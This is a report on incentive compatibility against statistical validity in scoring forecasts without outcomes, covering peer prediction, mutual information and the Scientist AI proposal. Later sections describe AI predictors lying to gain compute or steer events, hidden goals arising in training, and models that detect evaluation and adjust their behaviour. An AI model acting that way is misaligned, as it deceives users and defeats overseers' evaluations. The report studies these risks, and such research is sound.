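# Incentive compatibility and statistical validity in scoring a predictor that is not strategic

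## What are the two properties, and why are some forecasts scored without outcomes?

A probabilistic forecast gives a claim a probability between 0 and 1, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The usual way to judge a forecaster is to compare many of their forecasts with the ground truth, meaning the actual outcome or correct answer, once it is known. Weather services have long done this, and tournaments for predicting elections, wars and prices do it too.

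Some forecasts can't be scored against an outcome because nobody can observe it, or not soon enough. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a government deciding whether to mandate masks in a pandemic. The government wants to know how many deaths a mandate would prevent, but it can observe deaths only with the mandate or without it, not both. Asking forecasters to predict deaths separately for each case doesn't solve the problem. Governments are more likely to mandate masks when deaths are already high, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate. Causes can also be impossible to observe, as when a patient recovers after taking a drug and nobody can tell whether the drug was responsible. Other outcomes come too late to use. The number of people pandemics will kill over the next century is a definite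 quantity, but no forecaster alive today can wait to learn it.

In a milder version of the problem, the outcome arrives too late. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) mentions an intelligence agency that wants to hire analysts for their forecasting skill but can't put off hiring until enough questions have resolved.

People still put probabilities on all of these questions, and others have to decide whose probabilities to trust. This is why there is interest in scores without ground truth, which rate a forecaster from reports alone. Any such score must compare the forecast with a reference in place of the outcome, such as another person's report, a crowd average or the forecaster's own answers to related questions. A score of this kind can be good in two senses, and the difference between them is hard to see when forecasts are scored against outcomes.

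### Scoring against outcomes

The standard score is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives one event 60% and another 90%, and only the 90% event happens. The penalties are $(0-0.6)^2 = 0.36$ and $(1-0.9)^2 = 0.01$, for a Brier score of 0.185. Answering 50% to everything always earns 0.25. (Some authors double all these figures, so that the scale runs from 0 to 2.)

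The difference between forecast and outcome is squared so that a forecaster does best by announcing what she believes. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and he proposed this one in 1950. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) shows how it works with a forecaster who believes that an event has a 60% chance. Her expected penalty is 0.24 if she announces 0.6 and 0.2425 if she announces 0.65. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, she would expect 0.48 for announcing 0.6 and 0.47 for announcing 0.65. She would do best to announce that the event is certain, which has an expected penalty of 0.40.

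In general, if she believes $p$ and announces $x$, her expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = p(1-p) + (x-p)^2.$$

The forecaster cannot control the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when $x = p$. A rule that scores forecasts against outcomes is proper if the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her actual probability, and strictly proper if every other announcement gives a worse expected score. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, is also strictly proper.

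The same algebra holds if $p$ is the event's true probability rather than the forecaster's belief. A forecast equal to the true probability then scores better on average than any other forecast, whatever the forecasters' motives. Witkowski and colleagues define properness twice, once in an "incentive spirit" and once in an "evaluation spirit", and note that the definitions are equivalent. So anyone with access to outcomes can rely on the same inequality both to encourage honest forecasts and to measure accuracy.

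Even then, properness guarantees only that the true probability gets the best expected score, and proper scores can rank other forecasts differently. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.79 has a better expected Brier score than one of 0.6, but a worse expected logarithmic score. Brier scores also depend heavily on the questions. Forecasting the true probability averages 0.25 on coin flips and 0.09 on events with a 10% chance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate (the share of such events that happen). Someone who knows only the base rates scores about 0.149 on the whole set. Someone who also foresees every rare event perfectly scores 0.125, which is only about 0.024 better. Comparing two forecasters' Brier scores therefore makes sense only if they answered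 the same questions.

A single Brier score combines two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. The expected Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination, plus a term for the uncertainty of the questions, which is the same for everyone who answers them.

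Suppose that 50 of 100 days are humid and 50 are dry, and that it rains on 40 of the humid days and 10 of the dry ones. It rains on half of all days, so the uncertainty term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Forecaster | Announced chance of rain | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Informed | 80% if humid, 20% if dry | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
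| Overconfident | 100% if humid, 0% if dry | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same forecast every day, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The overconfident forecaster does better even though it is miscalibrated.

Real systems can also become better calibrated while their forecasts get worse. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a method for repairing the probabilities of image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. The method groups similar probabilities into bins and replaces each with the frequency observed in its bin. Another team had reported excellent calibration with a version that omits the usual final step of rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. On a standard set of pictures in ten categories, Resin confirmed that miscalibration fell to about a seventh of its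 original level, but the Brier score more than doubled and the share of misclassified pictures rose from about 5% to 11%. Scores based on agreement have a similar weakness, because a hundred forecasters who all recite the base rate agree completely even though their forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

### Three substitutes for the outcome

The simplest substitute uses the Brier formula with another forecast in place of the outcome. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasters, does this for questions from prediction platforms. Until a question resolves, the penalty is the squared distance between the model's forecast and the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. If the model's forecast is 70% and the crowd's is 62%, the penalty is 0.0064. The justification is that crowd forecasts get closer to the truth as the resolution date approaches. Karger and colleagues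 instead split forecasters into independent groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Witkowski and colleagues use a crowd average pushed toward 0 or 1, so that 70% becomes roughly 84%. The idea is that when several people lean the same way on separate evidence, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them has.

Peer prediction is a family of scores that reward a report for what it reveals about other participants' reports. It comes from economics, where participants typically answer a survey by choosing a category. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes a version by Dasgupta and Ghosh for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant was noisy. A reviewer gains a point if she and a peer agree about a restaurant they both visited. She loses a point if her report on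 a second restaurant matches the peer's report on a third. Agreement therefore raises her average score only if it is more frequent than the two reviewers' general habits would produce. Suppose both find the shared restaurant noisy 40% of the time, both find it quiet 30% of the time, and they disagree the other 30%, with each equally likely to be the one who finds it noisy. Honest reports then agree 70% of the time on the shared restaurant and 50.5% of the time across different ones, for an average score of 0.195. Two reviewers who call every restaurant noisy average zero. Theorists use set-ups like this to prove that honest reporting is a stable strategy.

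A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, and checking this doesn't require a second forecaster. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) put logically related questions to language models and tested the answers against ten rules, such as that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and that a claim can't be more likely than something it implies. They measured a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities. For example, if a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, a trader can bet against both and profit whichever party wins. The measure grows smoothly with the size of the error, and the researchers set the threshold for failing a check at about the violation that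 results from giving the two parties a combined 110%.

A theorem by Predd and colleagues supports the use of coherence. Under any proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that gets a lower penalty however events turn out. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% to an event and only 55% to a broader event that includes it. Answers of 60% and 90% would beat hers in every possible case, so we can tell that she has made a mistake before we know the outcome. But the theorem does not show that a coherent forecast is accurate. For example, a forecaster who puts 50% on every claim and 50% on its negation passes the negation check every time.

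### Incentive compatibility and statistical validity

A scoring scheme is incentive compatible if honest reporting is the best strategy for someone who wants a high score. The proof relies on assumptions. In the model of Shnayder and colleagues, for example, participants maximise their expected payment, have no other stake in what they report, and all know how their impressions correlate. Given the assumptions, the theorem holds even if nobody ever runs the scheme. When a score depends on other people's reports, the usual guarantee is a truthful equilibrium, in which no participant gains by lying while the others report honestly.

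Statistical validity is the degree to which a score tracks accuracy in a stated population of forecasters and questions. The definition doesn't refer to the forecasters' motives. One can estimate validity by comparing each forecaster's score with their accuracy on questions with known answers. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) reports such a check on 12 AI agents that graded one another's answers. The researchers ran it because a group can agree and still be wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.90 for the agents' peer scores and 0.54 for the grades they gave themselves.

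One can also derive validity from a statistical model. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* uses simulations to identify conditions under which a crowd average is a more reliable guide to the best available forecast than the single outcome that later occurs.

Validity is defined for a stated population, so the correlation of 0.90 applies only to those 12 agents and those questions. The researchers don't extend it to their open-ended tasks. Nobody can compute the correlation on questions without outcomes, which are the ones that such scores are needed for. For those questions, the score's validity always has to be extrapolated from questions that did resolve or from a model that one has reason to believe.

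Neither property implies the other. Suppose a large random prize, independent of the reports, is added to an incentive-compatible score. A participant who cares about her average score still does best by being honest, since her reports don't affect the prize, but the score becomes nearly useless for ranking forecasters over a modest number of questions. Conversely, distance from a crowd average may rank forecasters very well as long as they report what they think, but someone with private information would improve her score by withholding it and guessing the average.

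Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, make nearly the same distinction. They separate a scheme's robustness against strategic reporting from its measurement integrity, which is how well its rewards measure the quality of each person's reports. In their setting, students grade one another's work and receive a mark for how well they do it. They point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. They also observe that the theory of peer prediction has dealt overwhelmingly with robustness.

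That emphasis on incentive compatibility makes sense for people who want money or marks. This report argues that it is misplaced for a non-strategic predictor, one whose data, prior and model class determine its outputs regardless of what those outputs bring about. Some researchers propose building AI systems of this kind on purpose. Such a predictor doesn't choose its answers to improve its score, so a proof that honesty is the best strategy gives no assurance about it, and the lack of a proof is no objection to the score. The score needs to correlate with accuracy. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) suggests that this can happen in practice. It says that, on theory alone, one would expect peer prediction to work as an evaluation only for models trained on it as a reward. But when it was tested on ordinary Llama models without that training, the scores rose with accuracy across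 subject areas and with model size.

However, if developers train a model on the score, they adjust it toward outputs that score well. The model can then give the same answers as a strategic predictor, even if it never aimed for a high score. If the reference is a consensus, the model can learn to reproduce that consensus whether or not it is right.

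## What does a guarantee of truthful reporting establish, and what does it leave out?

It is easiest to judge a proof that honesty pays with one particular mechanism in view. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, imagine three friends who have watched a political debate. We want to pay them for their honest opinions on who won. One friend is the source and another is the target, and each of them reports an opinion. The third is the expert, who forecasts the target's report twice, before and after seeing the source's. The source's payment depends on how much her report improved the forecast:

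$$\log \Pr(\text{target's report} \mid \text{source's report}) - \log \Pr(\text{target's report})$$

Both probabilities come from the expert. The source's payment is positive if its report led the expert to put more probability on what the target actually reported, and negative if it led her to put less. For each of her two forecasts, the expert earns the logarithm of the probability she gave to the target's report. This is a proper scoring rule, so she does best by forecasting what she believes. The target earns nothing. But a coin toss decides which of the two reporters is the source after both have reported, so both have reason to report as a source would.

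To see what the payments measure, suppose the debate is replaced with a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The target and the source are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. The expert knows how accurate they are but has no evidence of her own, so before seeing the source's report she gives a 50% chance to each answer the target could report. Afterwards she gives a 68% chance to the answer the source reported. The source earns log(0.68/0.50), or 0.307, if the target agrees, and log(0.32/0.50), or −0.446, if not. The source's average payment is about 0.066 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

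| Source is right | Source and target agree | Payment if they agree | Payment if they disagree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.307 | −0.446 | 0.066 |
| 60% | 56% | 0.113 | −0.128 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 32% | −0.446 | 0.307 | 0.066 |

### The theorem and its assumptions

Suppose the source who is right 80% of the time thinks the answer is "yes" but reports "no". The expert believes the report and forecasts a 68% chance that the target will say "no", although the source's evidence implies a 68% chance of "yes". If the source lies like this every time, she averages −0.205, compared with 0.066 if she reports truthfully. Her report determines the expert's second forecast, and a proper rule scores that forecast, so she does best when it is the one she would make herself. The mechanism also subtracts a term that comes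 from the first forecast, which she can't influence.

Schoenebeck and Yu prove that honest reporting is a strict truthful equilibrium, meaning that anyone who lies while the others are honest expects to earn less than by being honest. They also prove that the three participants together earn more by being honest than in any other equilibrium, except those in which they only swap the labels of their answers.

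The proof assumes that all three share a prior, so before the debate they agree on how likely every combination of private impressions is. It also assumes that they update this prior by Bayes' rule and care only about their expected payment. The source's impressions must also be useful to the expert, in the sense that any two different impressions would sometimes lead her to different forecasts. The designer of the mechanism doesn't need to know the prior.

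The shared prior is probably the hardest of these assumptions to believe. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, which adapts the mechanism to language models, relaxes it. If there are many participants and experts whose priors are drawn independently from one population, nobody can expect to gain much by lying while the others are honest. This is because a lie tailored to one person's beliefs works badly on a large and varied group.

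### Equilibria without information

The guarantee depends on the others being honest. Suppose the target says "yes" whatever she thinks, and the expert knows this. The expert's forecast is then 100% "yes" both before and after the source's report, so the source earns zero whatever she says and loses nothing by always saying "yes" too. If they both do this, neither can gain by changing her behaviour alone, so this is also an equilibrium, even though the reports contain no information about the question. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof that every peer prediction mechanism has an uninformative equilibrium. The mechanism can compare a report only with other reports, so if those have nothing to do with the question, it can't reward anyone for thinking about it.

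Designers therefore try to make the uninformative equilibria pay less than honesty. The formula above does this for the source, who earns 0.066 on average if everyone is honest and zero if everyone says "yes". But the expert's payment is a sum of logarithms of probabilities, so it is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when she is certain of the target's report and is right. Three honest friends would earn −1.25 in total, compared with zero for three who always say "yes", so friends who took turns in the roles would do better by colluding. The version in Schoenebeck and Yu's theorem therefore subtracts three times the logarithm of the first forecast instead of once. The source can't affect that term, so her incentives stay the same, but the honest total rises to 0.13 while the uninformative total stays at zero.

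*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes a way to pay people for honest product reviews and shows why paying for agreement would fail. In its example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one, so if she is paid for matching the next review, she will report a good experience. The proposed method instead turns her review into a forecast of the next review and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects a score of −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies.

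Their mechanism requires the designer to know the prior, and some of its dishonest equilibria pay participants more than honest reporting does. Schoenebeck and Yu cite an online experiment in which participants found and used these equilibria, but Shnayder and colleagues mention another in which such equilibria caused little trouble.

Drazen Prelec's 2004 Bayesian Truth Serum removed the need to know the prior. It asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, and it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The original proof assumes infinitely many participants. Multi-task mechanisms, such as Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme for yes-or-no questions, don't need these predictions because they compare people's answers across several questions.

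### Mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, showed that these mechanisms have a common basis. When everyone is honest, each pays participants, on average, according to a measure of the information that their reports share. (In Miller and colleagues' case this requires subtracting a baseline from the payment.) The best-known measure is mutual information. For a source's report $S$ and a target's report $T$ it is

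$$I(S;T) = \sum_{s,t} \Pr(s,t)\,\log\frac{\Pr(s,t)}{\Pr(s)\Pr(t)}.$$

The fraction compares how often a pair of reports occurs with how often it would occur if the two people answered independently. In the worked example, both people answer "yes" 34% of the time, where independence would give 25%, and the source answers "yes" while the target answers "no" 16% of the time. The sum over all four pairs is 0.066, which is the source's average payment. Mutual information is zero if the reports are independent and positive otherwise.

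The data-processing inequality is a theorem about what happens to mutual information when someone alters one of the reports. If $S'$ is produced from $S$ by any rule, including a random one, without any further access to $T$, then

$$I(S';T) \le I(S;T).$$

Kong and Schoenebeck use the inequality to prove that a participant can't gain by reporting dishonestly. Anything she does with her private impression, such as lying about it, rounding it off or ignoring it, is a way of processing it, so her report can't share more information with someone else's report than the impression itself does. Given an unlimited supply of similar questions, no strategy beats honesty in their mechanism, even if the other participants are lying.

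The inequality doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it also bears on statistical validity. Suppose the source who is right 80% of the time flips a randomly chosen third of her answers. She is now right 60% of the time, and her average payment falls from 0.066 to 0.007. The drop is the same whether the cause is malice, a bad memory or a software fault. In general, if one predictor's reports are a degraded version of another's, they can't have higher mutual information with the target. This is the part of the theory that applies directly to a predictor with no stake in its score.

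It can also connect the score to the ground truth. Suppose the source's and target's reports are related only through the correct answer. The target's report is then a degraded version of that answer, and by the same inequality the source shares at least as much information with the correct answer as with the target. The source who is right 80% of the time shares 0.193 nats with the answer and 0.066 with the target. So under this assumption the average payment is a lower bound on how informative the source is about the truth. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) similarly assumes that a piece of text and the reference text it is compared with are independent given the task. If the source and target have instead read the same mistaken news report, they can share a lot of information unrelated to the correct answer.

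A second mechanism from Schoenebeck and Yu shows what can go wrong when the inequality doesn't apply. It pays the target, rather than the source, for the improvement in the forecast of her report. This works with the logarithmic rule, but Schoenebeck and Yu construct a case with three possible impressions in which, under the Brier rule, the target earns 0.0878 by being honest and 0.0990 by reporting the second impression whenever she has the first. The mechanism then fails on validity as well as incentive compatibility, because a careless reporter who can't tell the first impression from the second, and reports both as the second, would outscore a careful one.

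Even where the inequality applies, it gives only a limited guarantee of validity. It ranks two predictors only if one's reports are a degraded version of the other's, so it doesn't show which of two forecasters with different knowledge is better. It also concerns true mutual information, whereas the mechanism calculates scores from the expert's probabilities. If the expert wrongly believed that the 80% source was right only 20% of the time, that source would score −0.205 on average, below the 0.007 of a 60% source whose accuracy the expert judged correctly.

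The inequality holds only on average. Burrell and Schoenebeck make this point about an earlier proposal by Kong to judge mechanisms by whether they reward better reports. The proposal concerns expected payments, but people ask whether the payment they actually got was fair. In the worked example, the 80% source disagrees with the target on 32% of questions, and the 60% source earns more on every one of them. If both sources are scored against the same target, the better source needs about 100 questions to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead. If the correct answers were known, about 30 questions would be enough when counting each source's correct answers.

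### What the guarantee leaves out

Schoenebeck and Yu's theorem has no variable for the correct answer. Its shared prior covers only the three participants' private impressions, so the theorem applies even to questions that may have no correct answer, such as who won a debate. In the theorem, a report is "truthful" if it matches the participant's impression. The correct answer in the worked example is our addition.

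Suppose now that the source and target both hold a common misconception, and each is right only 20% of the time. They are both right 4% of the time and both wrong 64% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. Every combination of reports occurs exactly as often as it did when both were right 80% of the time, so no score computed from the reports alone could distinguish the two pairs. The expert makes the same forecasts, the source earns the same 0.066, and honesty is still the best strategy.

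A related problem arises when a single source is right 20% of the time and the target is right 80% of the time. The source earns 0.066, as much as one who is right 80% of the time, because mutual information measures how much a report reveals, and the expert knows to read her reports backwards. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that incentives have a corresponding limit. No truthful mechanism that works without knowing the prior can always reward honesty strictly more than a strategy in which participants consistently swap labels. They don't find this very worrying, since swapping labels takes as much effort as honesty and seems unnatural and risky. That is a reasonable reply when people choose their strategy, but it doesn't help with a predictor that has a topic backwards by mistake.

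Good incentives can still improve people's beliefs indirectly. Miller and colleagues show that the designer can multiply all payments by a constant without affecting honesty, and can choose one large enough to make careful work worthwhile. If studying the question would raise the source's accuracy from 60% to 80%, her average payment would rise by 0.059 nats. At a hundred dollars per nat, she would study whenever it cost her less than about six dollars a question. But this works only if the source can decide to study harder, which a predictor cannot do if its data and model class are already fixed.

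A flat payment shows the gap between honesty and measurement most plainly. If every participant receives five dollars whatever they report, nobody can gain by lying, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. Miller and colleagues note the same for the case with no payments at all. The scheme is truthful in this weak sense, but it measures nothing because everyone gets the same score. Theorists exclude such schemes by requiring a strict equilibrium, in which lying lowers a participant's expected payment.

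Adding a random prize that doesn't depend on the reports also leaves a strict equilibrium intact, so strictness doesn't ensure that payments reliably show which source is better. In the worked example, suppose each source's payment on every question goes up or down by 1, depending on a separate coin toss. The better source now needs about 1,650 questions, instead of 100, to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead. If each toss changes the payment by 10, she needs about 155,000.

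Designers sometimes add terms that, like a coin toss, change a score without changing incentives. Miller and colleagues balance their budget by subtracting from each reviewer's payment the amount that some other reviewer earned. The first reviewer can't influence that amount, so her incentives stay the same, but her score now depends partly on the other reviewer's luck. The extra terms that Schoenebeck and Yu subtract to discourage collusion can have the same effect. In the worked example they are constant, because the expert always starts at 50%. But if the target says "yes" only 10% of the time, they give the source 4.6 nats when the target says "yes" and 0.2 when the target says "no", which the source can't influence. Two equally good sources with different targets could therefore end up with very different totals.

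Miller and colleagues compared three proper scoring rules, the logarithmic, the quadratic (the Brier score in another form) and the spherical, for reviewers whose impressions follow a bell curve. They scaled each rule to induce the same effort, and found that the variance of the payments was about a fifth lower under the logarithmic rule than under the other two. They suggested that this rule might therefore be better for deciding which reviewers to invite back, since it would take fewer reviews to evaluate them reliably. All three rules make honesty the best strategy, so the guarantee of truthful reporting gives no reason to prefer one over another.

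## When is a predictor not strategic?

A proof that honesty gives a forecaster the best expected score is useful only if the forecaster might otherwise lie. We don't need such a proof for a thermometer, because its reading doesn't change to suit whoever checks it. It can still be wrong because it is badly made or badly placed, so we only need to check its accuracy. Whether an AI predictor can be like a thermometer in this respect depends on how its developers build it.

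The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a design called the Scientist AI that is meant to have this property. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described it without equations, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a formal version. LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is trying to build it.

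The design centres on a predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its developers would train it to approximate a Bayesian posterior. The calculation of a posterior starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every candidate theory of the world and, in this design, gives more weight to theories with short descriptions. The data then raise or lower each probability, depending on how well the theory explains them. The prediction is the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by the updated probabilities. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one gives a new drug a 40% chance of causing harm while the other gives it no chance. The posterior answer is 20%, whereas a predictor trained in the ordinary way might adopt one of the theories and answer 40% or 0%.

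Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest in the sense of "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". They mean that its prior, data and model class (the range of theories it can represent) determine its answers, whatever effects those answers have. They add that such a predictor can still be mistaken.

### Recording claims as claims

Most training data for language models is text that people wrote for their own purposes. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained directly on such text learns how people pursue their goals through language, as well as facts about the world. It also learns to repeat confident claims whether or not they are true.

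The Scientist AI's training data would therefore come in two forms. Direct measurements, proofs and program outputs go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a record of which source said it and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society has stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record that it said so is true, and the predictor can learn from it without accepting the claim.

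During training, the predictor has to explain why each source said what it did. The possible explanations must always include that the claim is true, so the predictor must estimate a probability for the claim itself. Users can then ask about the claim in the form reserved for facts, instead of asking what somebody would say about it.

For example, suppose a claim starts at 50%, and a careful source would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. After hearing the claim from that source, the predictor should raise its probability to 90%. A second careful source who checked independently should raise it to about 99%, but one who copied the first should leave it at 90%. A society that exists to promote the claim would make it whether or not it were true, so its statement is no evidence.

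### Consequence-invariant training

Even a predictor trained only for accuracy can gain a reason to mislead. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that an AI rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions could lie now to get more computing power later, or to make the world easier to predict.

Bengio and colleagues give a toy example in which forecasts influence events. A number goes up or down by one at each step. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that it will go up, that becomes the true probability. All these forecasts are calibrated, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and about 0.19 for a forecast of 25% or 75%. A predictor rewarded for its score against outcomes would therefore learn to influence the number, even though the scoring rule is proper.

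Their remedy is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing may reward a predictor, or select it over another, because of what happens when people use its answers. The developers fix the dataset in advance. They may later add observed effects of the predictor's answers to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

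The formal definition requires the training process to treat a predictor and its relabelled version the same way, for any relabelling of future events that leaves the prior unchanged, such as swapping up and down in the toy example. If a predictor has this symmetry and its forecasts lean upward when the number is at 5, they must lean downward equally when it is at −5. The predictor can't steer the number to 10 from both places, because its forecasts would have to lean upward at both. It could still steer the number to 0, which the relabelling leaves unchanged. A predictor that answers 50% to every question satisfies the definition, so the property doesn't imply accuracy.

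Self-fulfilling forecasts raise a further difficulty, since several answers may be equally correct. The 2025 proposal was to ask about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. But people who act on a forecast want to know about the world in which they have received it. In the 2026 version, the question is what would happen if the system released a particular answer, and separate code that people can audit chooses among the self-consistent answers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

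### What this means for scoring

If the design works as intended, the predictor gives the same answer whether we score it with an incentive-compatible mechanism, by its distance from a crowd average, or not at all. We therefore don't need a truthful equilibrium at evaluation time and can use whichever score best tracks accuracy, even one that a strategic participant could easily game.

The predictor can still be wrong. The posterior may be wrong because the data are poor, the prior is bad or the model class leaves out the right theory. The network also only approximates the posterior, because computing it exactly would take far too long. A score might detect some approximation errors. For example, Bengio and colleagues warn that a network's quick answers may be incoherent, and coherence checks can catch some of this incoherence.

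Errors in the posterior may not produce inconsistent answers or disagreement between predictors. Suppose every trial of a drug in the dataset left out the patients who got worse. The posterior will assign a high probability to the drug being safe, and the predictor's answers to related questions will be consistent. A second predictor trained on the same records will agree with it. Neither predictor is lying, and a score based on coherence or agreement will be excellent.

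The design's guarantee against overconfidence doesn't help here. It counts an answer as a failure if the network is confident and the posterior is not, for example if the network assigns a probability above 95% and the posterior assigns one below 90%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become rare with enough training, assuming the network converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. But if the posterior assigns 97% to a falsehood, a network that does the same hasn't failed by this standard. Someone choosing a score still needs to find out whether it would detect the falsehood.

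### Choosing, selection and imitation

A predictor can be "strategic" in several senses. Suppose its evidence supports 30% but it answers 60%, as its peers do. It might have chosen 60% because it calculated that this would earn a better score. Or its developers might have trained it on a score that rewarded closeness to peers, so that it now answers 60% without any such calculation. It might also be imitating analysts in its data who moved their forecasts toward the consensus to protect their reputations. The design handles these cases differently, and the argument for it is stronger in some than in others.

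Recording claims as claims is meant to exclude imitation, but whether it does depends on two assumptions. First, the best explanations of what people say must usually involve facts about the world, not just other things people have said. Second, questions in the factual form must keep their intended meaning even in fields such as politics, where the data contain almost nothing but claims. Bengio and colleagues say these premises need empirical testing, such as checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and whether the predictor separates what is true from what someone would say. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, objects that training on human data brings back a model that can play a malicious character. The design does require a predictor that can model such characters. It relies on factual questions to avoid getting the characters'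 opinions as answers, and this defence is only as strong as the second assumption.

The rules for training are meant to exclude selection. Consequence invariance forbids rewards for effects on the world, but it may not forbid a reward for agreeing with other models, since a developer can calculate agreement without anyone using the answers. A separate requirement that the training objective have the posterior as its only optimum does exclude that reward, because a bonus for agreement would generally move the optimum toward the consensus. These safeguards depend on developers following the rules, and Bengio and colleagues say the formal version of consequence invariance is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. Selection can also happen after training. If a developer trains ten predictors and keeps the one whose answers are closest to the crowd's, its answers have been selected for their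 score even though no predictor was trying to score well.

That leaves deliberate choice. Training might, by accident, produce a network with hidden goals, and no rule can simply forbid this. Bengio and colleagues argue instead that it is very improbable in the cases that matter most to them, which are harms that require many coordinated errors. They prove that

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

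Here $R$ is an upper bound on the share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised networks that fit the objective about equally well, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The theorem is simple algebra, so the argument depends on $C$ and $R$ being small. Neither can be computed directly in practice.

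To suggest how small $R$ might be, they imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. Seriously harming 100 users might require it to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

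The argument is much weaker for the kind of strategic behaviour that matters for scoring. Moving every forecast toward the expected consensus is a single simple habit that doesn't require thousands of separate errors to align. The training objective does penalise this habit, because it moves answers away from the posterior. But the objective also penalises honest errors of the same size, and some errors will remain as long as computing power is limited.

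### Truthfulness as insurance

Everything so far assumes that someone can build a predictor to this specification. The 2026 paper gives requirements for processing the data, but no finished method and no experiments. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that LawZero planned to start both by training small models from scratch and by fine-tuning larger existing models, which means training them further on the new objective. Fine-tuning takes much less computing, but Bengio said that the mathematical guarantee does not hold for fine-tuned models. The first systems large enough to be useful may therefore be built from ordinary language models.

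Some readers also doubt that predictors and agents are as clearly distinct as the design requires. In a LessWrong discussion of the 2025 proposal *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter noted that a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays its highest-rated moves, and expected the safeguards to fail at superhuman ability. A defender replied that an agent is worrying because it adjusts its outputs to our planned response so that the same result follows whatever we plan. A predictor's answers depend only on what is true, except in the case of self-fulfilling forecasts. The defender agreed that agency is a matter of degree, but thought it much less likely to emerge when training rewards the outputs themselves rather than their effects.

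The models that people want to score today are even further from the ideal. Developers train them to imitate human text and then to produce responses that people rate highly. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Such a model might also adjust its forecasts in response to how they are scored.

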